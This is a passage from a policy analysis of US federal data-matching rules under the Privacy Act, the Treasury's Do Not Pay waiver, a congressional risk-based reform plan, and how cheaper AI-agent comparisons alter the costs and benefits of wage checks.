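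That May, the Agriculture Department cited the first order when it asked states for the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who had applied for food aid, according to *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a February 2026 plan from Congresswoman Trahan's office for rewriting the Privacy Act. Lawsuits have since obstructed the effort.

GAO estimates that the federal government made $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, of which about $153 billion was overpayments (FOX 7 Austin, *Federal government made $186B in improper payments last fiscal year*, 2026). The total was $24 billion higher than the year before, largely because more programs reported estimates.

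The second step is weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) counts $765.8 billion in overpayments from 2021 to 2024 that agencies traced to problems with data access. For 73 percent of that money, the agency already had access to the data but failed to check it. The matching rules can explain only part of the rest, which also includes cases where no database holds the necessary fact, such as how much of the year a child lived with a parent. Agencies classified these causes themselves, so the split is rough, but it suggests matching agreements are a small part of the problem.

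Separate statutes limit who may use tax returns and the directory of new hires, which are among the most useful data, so waiving matching agreements would not make either available.

The fourth step is the most convincing, because a new agreement can take nine or ten months. If the 1,900 recipients whom the wage check correctly flags are each overpaid $210 a month, a ten-month wait costs about $4 million in overpayments, which are difficult and expensive to recover.

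The fifth step leaves out what an agreement does before the match. Verification happens after the match, too late to keep an agent out of a woman's hospital records. A list of permitted fields can keep the agent out, and an agency needs some written agreement to set that list.

### The argument about paperwork

The opposite criticism is that the matching rules may not protect people, because there is little sign that they have changed what agencies do. The House committee wrote in 1988, before the matching rules existed, that it knew of no match the Privacy Act had prevented. The boards those rules created have also refused almost no matches.

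An agency can often avoid the rules, perhaps by merging its databases first, working with an inspector general or buying commercial data. Its routine uses can also be broad. Trahan's office found that the Transportation Department may, for counterterrorism purposes, give foreign governments records from a system for consumer complaints about trucking and bus companies.

Order 14249 extended this method to the whole government. Vought supplied the exact wording of the new routine use and gave agencies until 19 September 2025 to propose adding it wherever it was relevant. Trahan's office argues that Congress should decide whether to allow an exception this wide.

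The paperwork also takes up privacy staff's time. According to Trahan's office, agencies often need months or years to update a public notice, and the Privacy Act imposes the same requirements on a routine personnel system as on SAVE. The report argues that this draws attention away from the riskiest uses of data. The paperwork also pushes agencies with deadlines toward data brokers, even though the Act requires agencies to collect information from the person concerned where practicable.

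The lack of refusals is not enough to support this argument, because a rule can also work by narrowing a proposal before anyone votes on it. Under its matching agreement, HUD received only listed fields from the directory of new hires, while HHS gave DOGE staff access to the directory itself. One comparison proves little, but this difference is what we would expect if writing an agreement makes officials decide which data they need.

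In comments to Trahan, EPIC acknowledged that the Privacy Act can slow agencies down but called this necessary to protect people's information. It wants Congress to allow need-to-know access only where that access is reasonably necessary and proportionate to an employee's duties, and to limit routine uses more clearly. It also wants courts to be able to order agencies to stop unlawful disclosures.

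None of EPIC's proposals concerns matching agreements. One, on AI, would require an agency to get a person's consent before using her records to train a model. An agent can read records without being trained on them, so this proposal would affect the wage-check agent only if someone trained a model on its transcripts.

### Trahan's plan to regulate by risk

Trahan's office accepts part of both criticisms. Under its plan, Congress would assign each purpose a risk level, then impose few requirements on low-risk uses and strict ones on high-risk uses. Agencies could use personal data only for purposes that Congress had authorized or listed as exceptions. The routine-use and need-to-know exceptions would end, and a president could no longer create a new purpose by executive order.

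The plan would keep parts of the matching rules. Verification and the right to contest would apply to some high-risk uses. It would move the contents of matching agreements to a public, searchable inventory of purposes, modeled partly on Estonia's catalogue of government databases. It would abolish the data integrity boards, which it calls "ineffectual", and rely on each agency's chief privacy officer and a new investigative body in Congress. That body could see activity data from agencies' systems directly, which would avoid some of the trouble GAO had in auditing DOGE.

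Several of these changes would suit AI agents. The plan would cover data that a department combines internally, so it could not avoid the rules by merging databases first. Protection would no longer depend on whether an agency retrieves records by name, a test the report calls outdated partly because people can now query AI systems in ordinary language. An official would apply for access for a specific purpose instead of access to a whole database, and that access would end when the statute behind the purpose expired.

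The plan is weak where an agent's task changes as it works. Correcting addresses might count as low-risk, but an agent doing it could come across undeclared wages. The agency would need a rule that stopped the agent before it moved into a high-risk use. Abolishing the boards would also remove the source agency's formal vote on a match, and a chief privacy officer who reports to the head of the agency that wants the data is a poor replacement.

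Congress would also have a great deal of work to do, because the report recommends that Congress, rather than OMB, set the risk levels. The report acknowledges that agencies would need more money and staff.

Some matches can be made safer without action by Congress. The Agriculture Department's National Accuracy Clearinghouse looks for people who receive food aid in two states at once. States convert names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into codes before sharing them, so the clearinghouse can find duplicates without storing those details. It was operating in 11 states when Trahan's office wrote its report. A wage check needs actual amounts, so this method could help only with the first step, finding the same person in both files.

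### The Do Not Pay waiver as a trial

The government is already testing a lighter set of rules with Do Not Pay, which gives agencies access to databases such as those of deaths, barred contractors and people with overdue federal debts. Staff can look up one person or send a whole payment file, and an agency can also connect its own software, which an AI agent could use. The paying agency decides what to do about a match, so a match does not normally stop a payment by itself.

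The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) put Vought's memo into effect. The waiver covers only matches that go through Do Not Pay and concern certain kinds of spending, including grants, insurance claims and refunds but not salaries or travel.

| | Ordinary matching program | Under the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms | Matching agreement with eleven required terms | Data sharing agreement with at least five |
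| Approval by a data integrity board | Required | No matching agreement to approve |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Required for each program | Not required for each program |
| Duration | 18 months, plus a renewal of up to a year | Up to 10 September 2029 |
| GAO's access to records | A required term of the agreement | Not among the required terms |
| Reports to OMB and Congress, and public notice | Required | Required |
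| Verification, notice of findings and time to contest | Required | Required |
| Yearly Privacy Act training for the officials involved | Not a condition of matching | Required |

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service says that data sharing agreements preserve the Privacy Act's safeguards. They largely preserve the rules on security and copying, but the waiver removes the steps that required an agency to justify a particular match to someone outside the program.

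More agencies have begun to use it. Modern Action (2026), a civic website, reports that OPM's retirement office joined HHS and the Treasury in August. The Treasury match can last more than three years. PRIA's *Treasury Expands 'Do Not Pay' Database Matching* (2026) lists the data involved, including bank account numbers, sex, and home and work addresses. Some of this may help confirm identities, but under the ordinary rules a board could have asked whether the match needed all of it.

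In the best-known result, from July, the Treasury had screened more than 885 million payments and flagged over 4,900 to dead people, worth nearly $99 million, according to KTVU's *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals* (2026). The flagged payments were about one in 180,000. The Cato Institute's *Treasury’s Do Not Pay System Prevents Nearly $100 Million in Payment Errors* (2026) notes that the count began in March 2025, almost six months before the waiver, so the figure does not show what the waiver achieved.

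Congress passed legislation that opened Social Security's full death file to Do Not Pay for a three-year trial, and GAO (2026) reports that it has since made the access permanent. In its first year the trial identified or prevented $113.5 million in improper payments at a cost of $4.6 million, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group. This is good evidence that sharing data can pay for itself, but it is a weak case for dropping matching agreements, because the access came through legislation and because a death is simpler to check than someone's income in a given month.

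Even death records produce false matches. The Defense Department found that most of its Do Not Pay matches were wrong, often because a vendor's taxpayer number was the same as a dead person's Social Security number. Both have nine digits, and the software does not distinguish between them.

The Treasury must report to OMB every year on how well the waiver prevents improper payments and protects privacy, and must decide by March 2029 whether to continue it. Vought's memo does not require the Treasury to publish the reports. The Treasury could make the trial informative by publishing how long each match took to set up, how many hits proved false and how many people contested a finding, for matches with and without the waiver.

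### What the savings figures leave out

The waiver also removes the one step meant to show whether a match is worth running. In 1986 GAO set out a method in *Computer Matching*. An agency adds the overpayments it will avoid to the past overpayments it will recover, then subtracts the cost of staff and computing. OMB later told agencies to use such analyses to "weed out" matches with only marginal results.

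Agencies seldom analyze the costs and benefits of matching properly. GAO's 2014 review found that their analyses did not consistently cover them. One Medicare agreement to screen health care providers through Do Not Pay lists costs of $351,430 over three years but no figure for savings. In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the agencies acknowledged that their analysis therefore does not show that the match is likely to be cost-effective. They went ahead because they considered it the most efficient way to get the information. They may well be right, since HHS credited Do Not Pay with stopping $2.6 billion in payments by the Medicare agency in 2024. HHS was able to produce that figure, so it should be able to include an estimate of savings in the agreement.

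The totals for Do Not Pay vary too much to settle the question. The Fiscal Service reported $652.7 million prevented or recovered in fiscal year 2023, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which helps run the system, counted $2.82 billion in improper and stopped payments for 2024. The Treasury has also changed its performance measures several times, and its counts may include false matches and payments that agencies later found to be proper.

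Agencies have mixed opinions of Do Not Pay. Of the 48 that reported using it in 2024, 15 said it did not help them prevent improper payments, and 19 had found incorrect information in it. Some agencies already had access to the same data elsewhere, so for them the system mainly added work.

### How agents change the calculation

An AI agent makes each comparison cheaper, but a false match harms the person it flags as much as before. GAO's method counts what the agency saves but not the harm to that person.

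Suppose the benefits agency considers checking the wages of a different group of 100,000 people, only 0.1 percent of whom have unreported wages. The match is as accurate as before, so it finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 2,997 other people. Each correct hit saves $2,520 over a year, and checking each hit costs $25 of an official's time. An agent cuts the cost of a comparison from $2 to one cent. All these figures are invented.

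| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments avoided | $239,400 | $239,400 |
| Cost of comparisons | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of checking hits | $77,300 | $77,300 |
| Result for the agency | −$37,900 | $161,100 |
| Cost to innocent people, at $100 each | $299,700 | $299,700 |
| Result including them | −$337,600 | −$138,600 |

The agent makes the check look worthwhile to an agency that would otherwise lose money on it and probably not run it. But 97 percent of the people the check flags are innocent, and if being wrongly flagged costs each of them more than about $54 in lost time and worry, the check does more harm than good.

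Verification can reverse this result. If officials first get pay records from employers and clear 95 percent of the false hits before contacting anyone, only about 150 innocent people receive a letter. The check would then be worth doing even if each letter cost its recipient $1,000, as long as $25 still covered the official's work. Verification therefore matters more as matching gets cheaper, and the waiver leaves it in place.

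Making comparisons less expensive also removes an unplanned limit on searches. When a match was expensive to run, an agency had a reason to search only where it expected to find something. An AI agent lets the agency search many more groups. A cost-benefit analysis that includes the effects on the people flagged would be one way to restore the limit.

Agents could also make delay less of a problem by drafting agreements, comparing lists of fields and estimating savings from earlier matches. But much of the nine or ten months is spent on negotiation and legal review, which officials should still do themselves.

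### Facts and values

Better records could settle part of this dispute. Agencies could measure how much they overpay while waiting for an agreement, how often matches flag the wrong person, and whether negotiation reduces the data they share. The results might persuade some critics, because those who call the rules too heavy and those who call them useless both rely on guesses about what agencies would do without the rules.

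Even if everyone accepted the same figures, people would still disagree about how to weigh money saved for taxpayers against the trouble caused to someone who did nothing wrong. The $100 in the table is partly an estimate of lost time and partly a judgment about how much worry should count. People would also disagree about who should authorize a new use of data. Supporters of the executive orders can point to an elected president's responsibility for how agencies spend money, while Trahan's office wants Congress to approve each purpose.

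People also disagree about whether a search harms those it does not flag. In the original wage check, 95,160 of the 100,000 recipients would never hear from an official. Someone who cares only about wrong decisions would say the search does not harm them, and could accept almost any number of searches if verification worked well. Someone who thinks the government should have a reason before it looks through a person's records would say the search harms all 100,000, however accurate it is.
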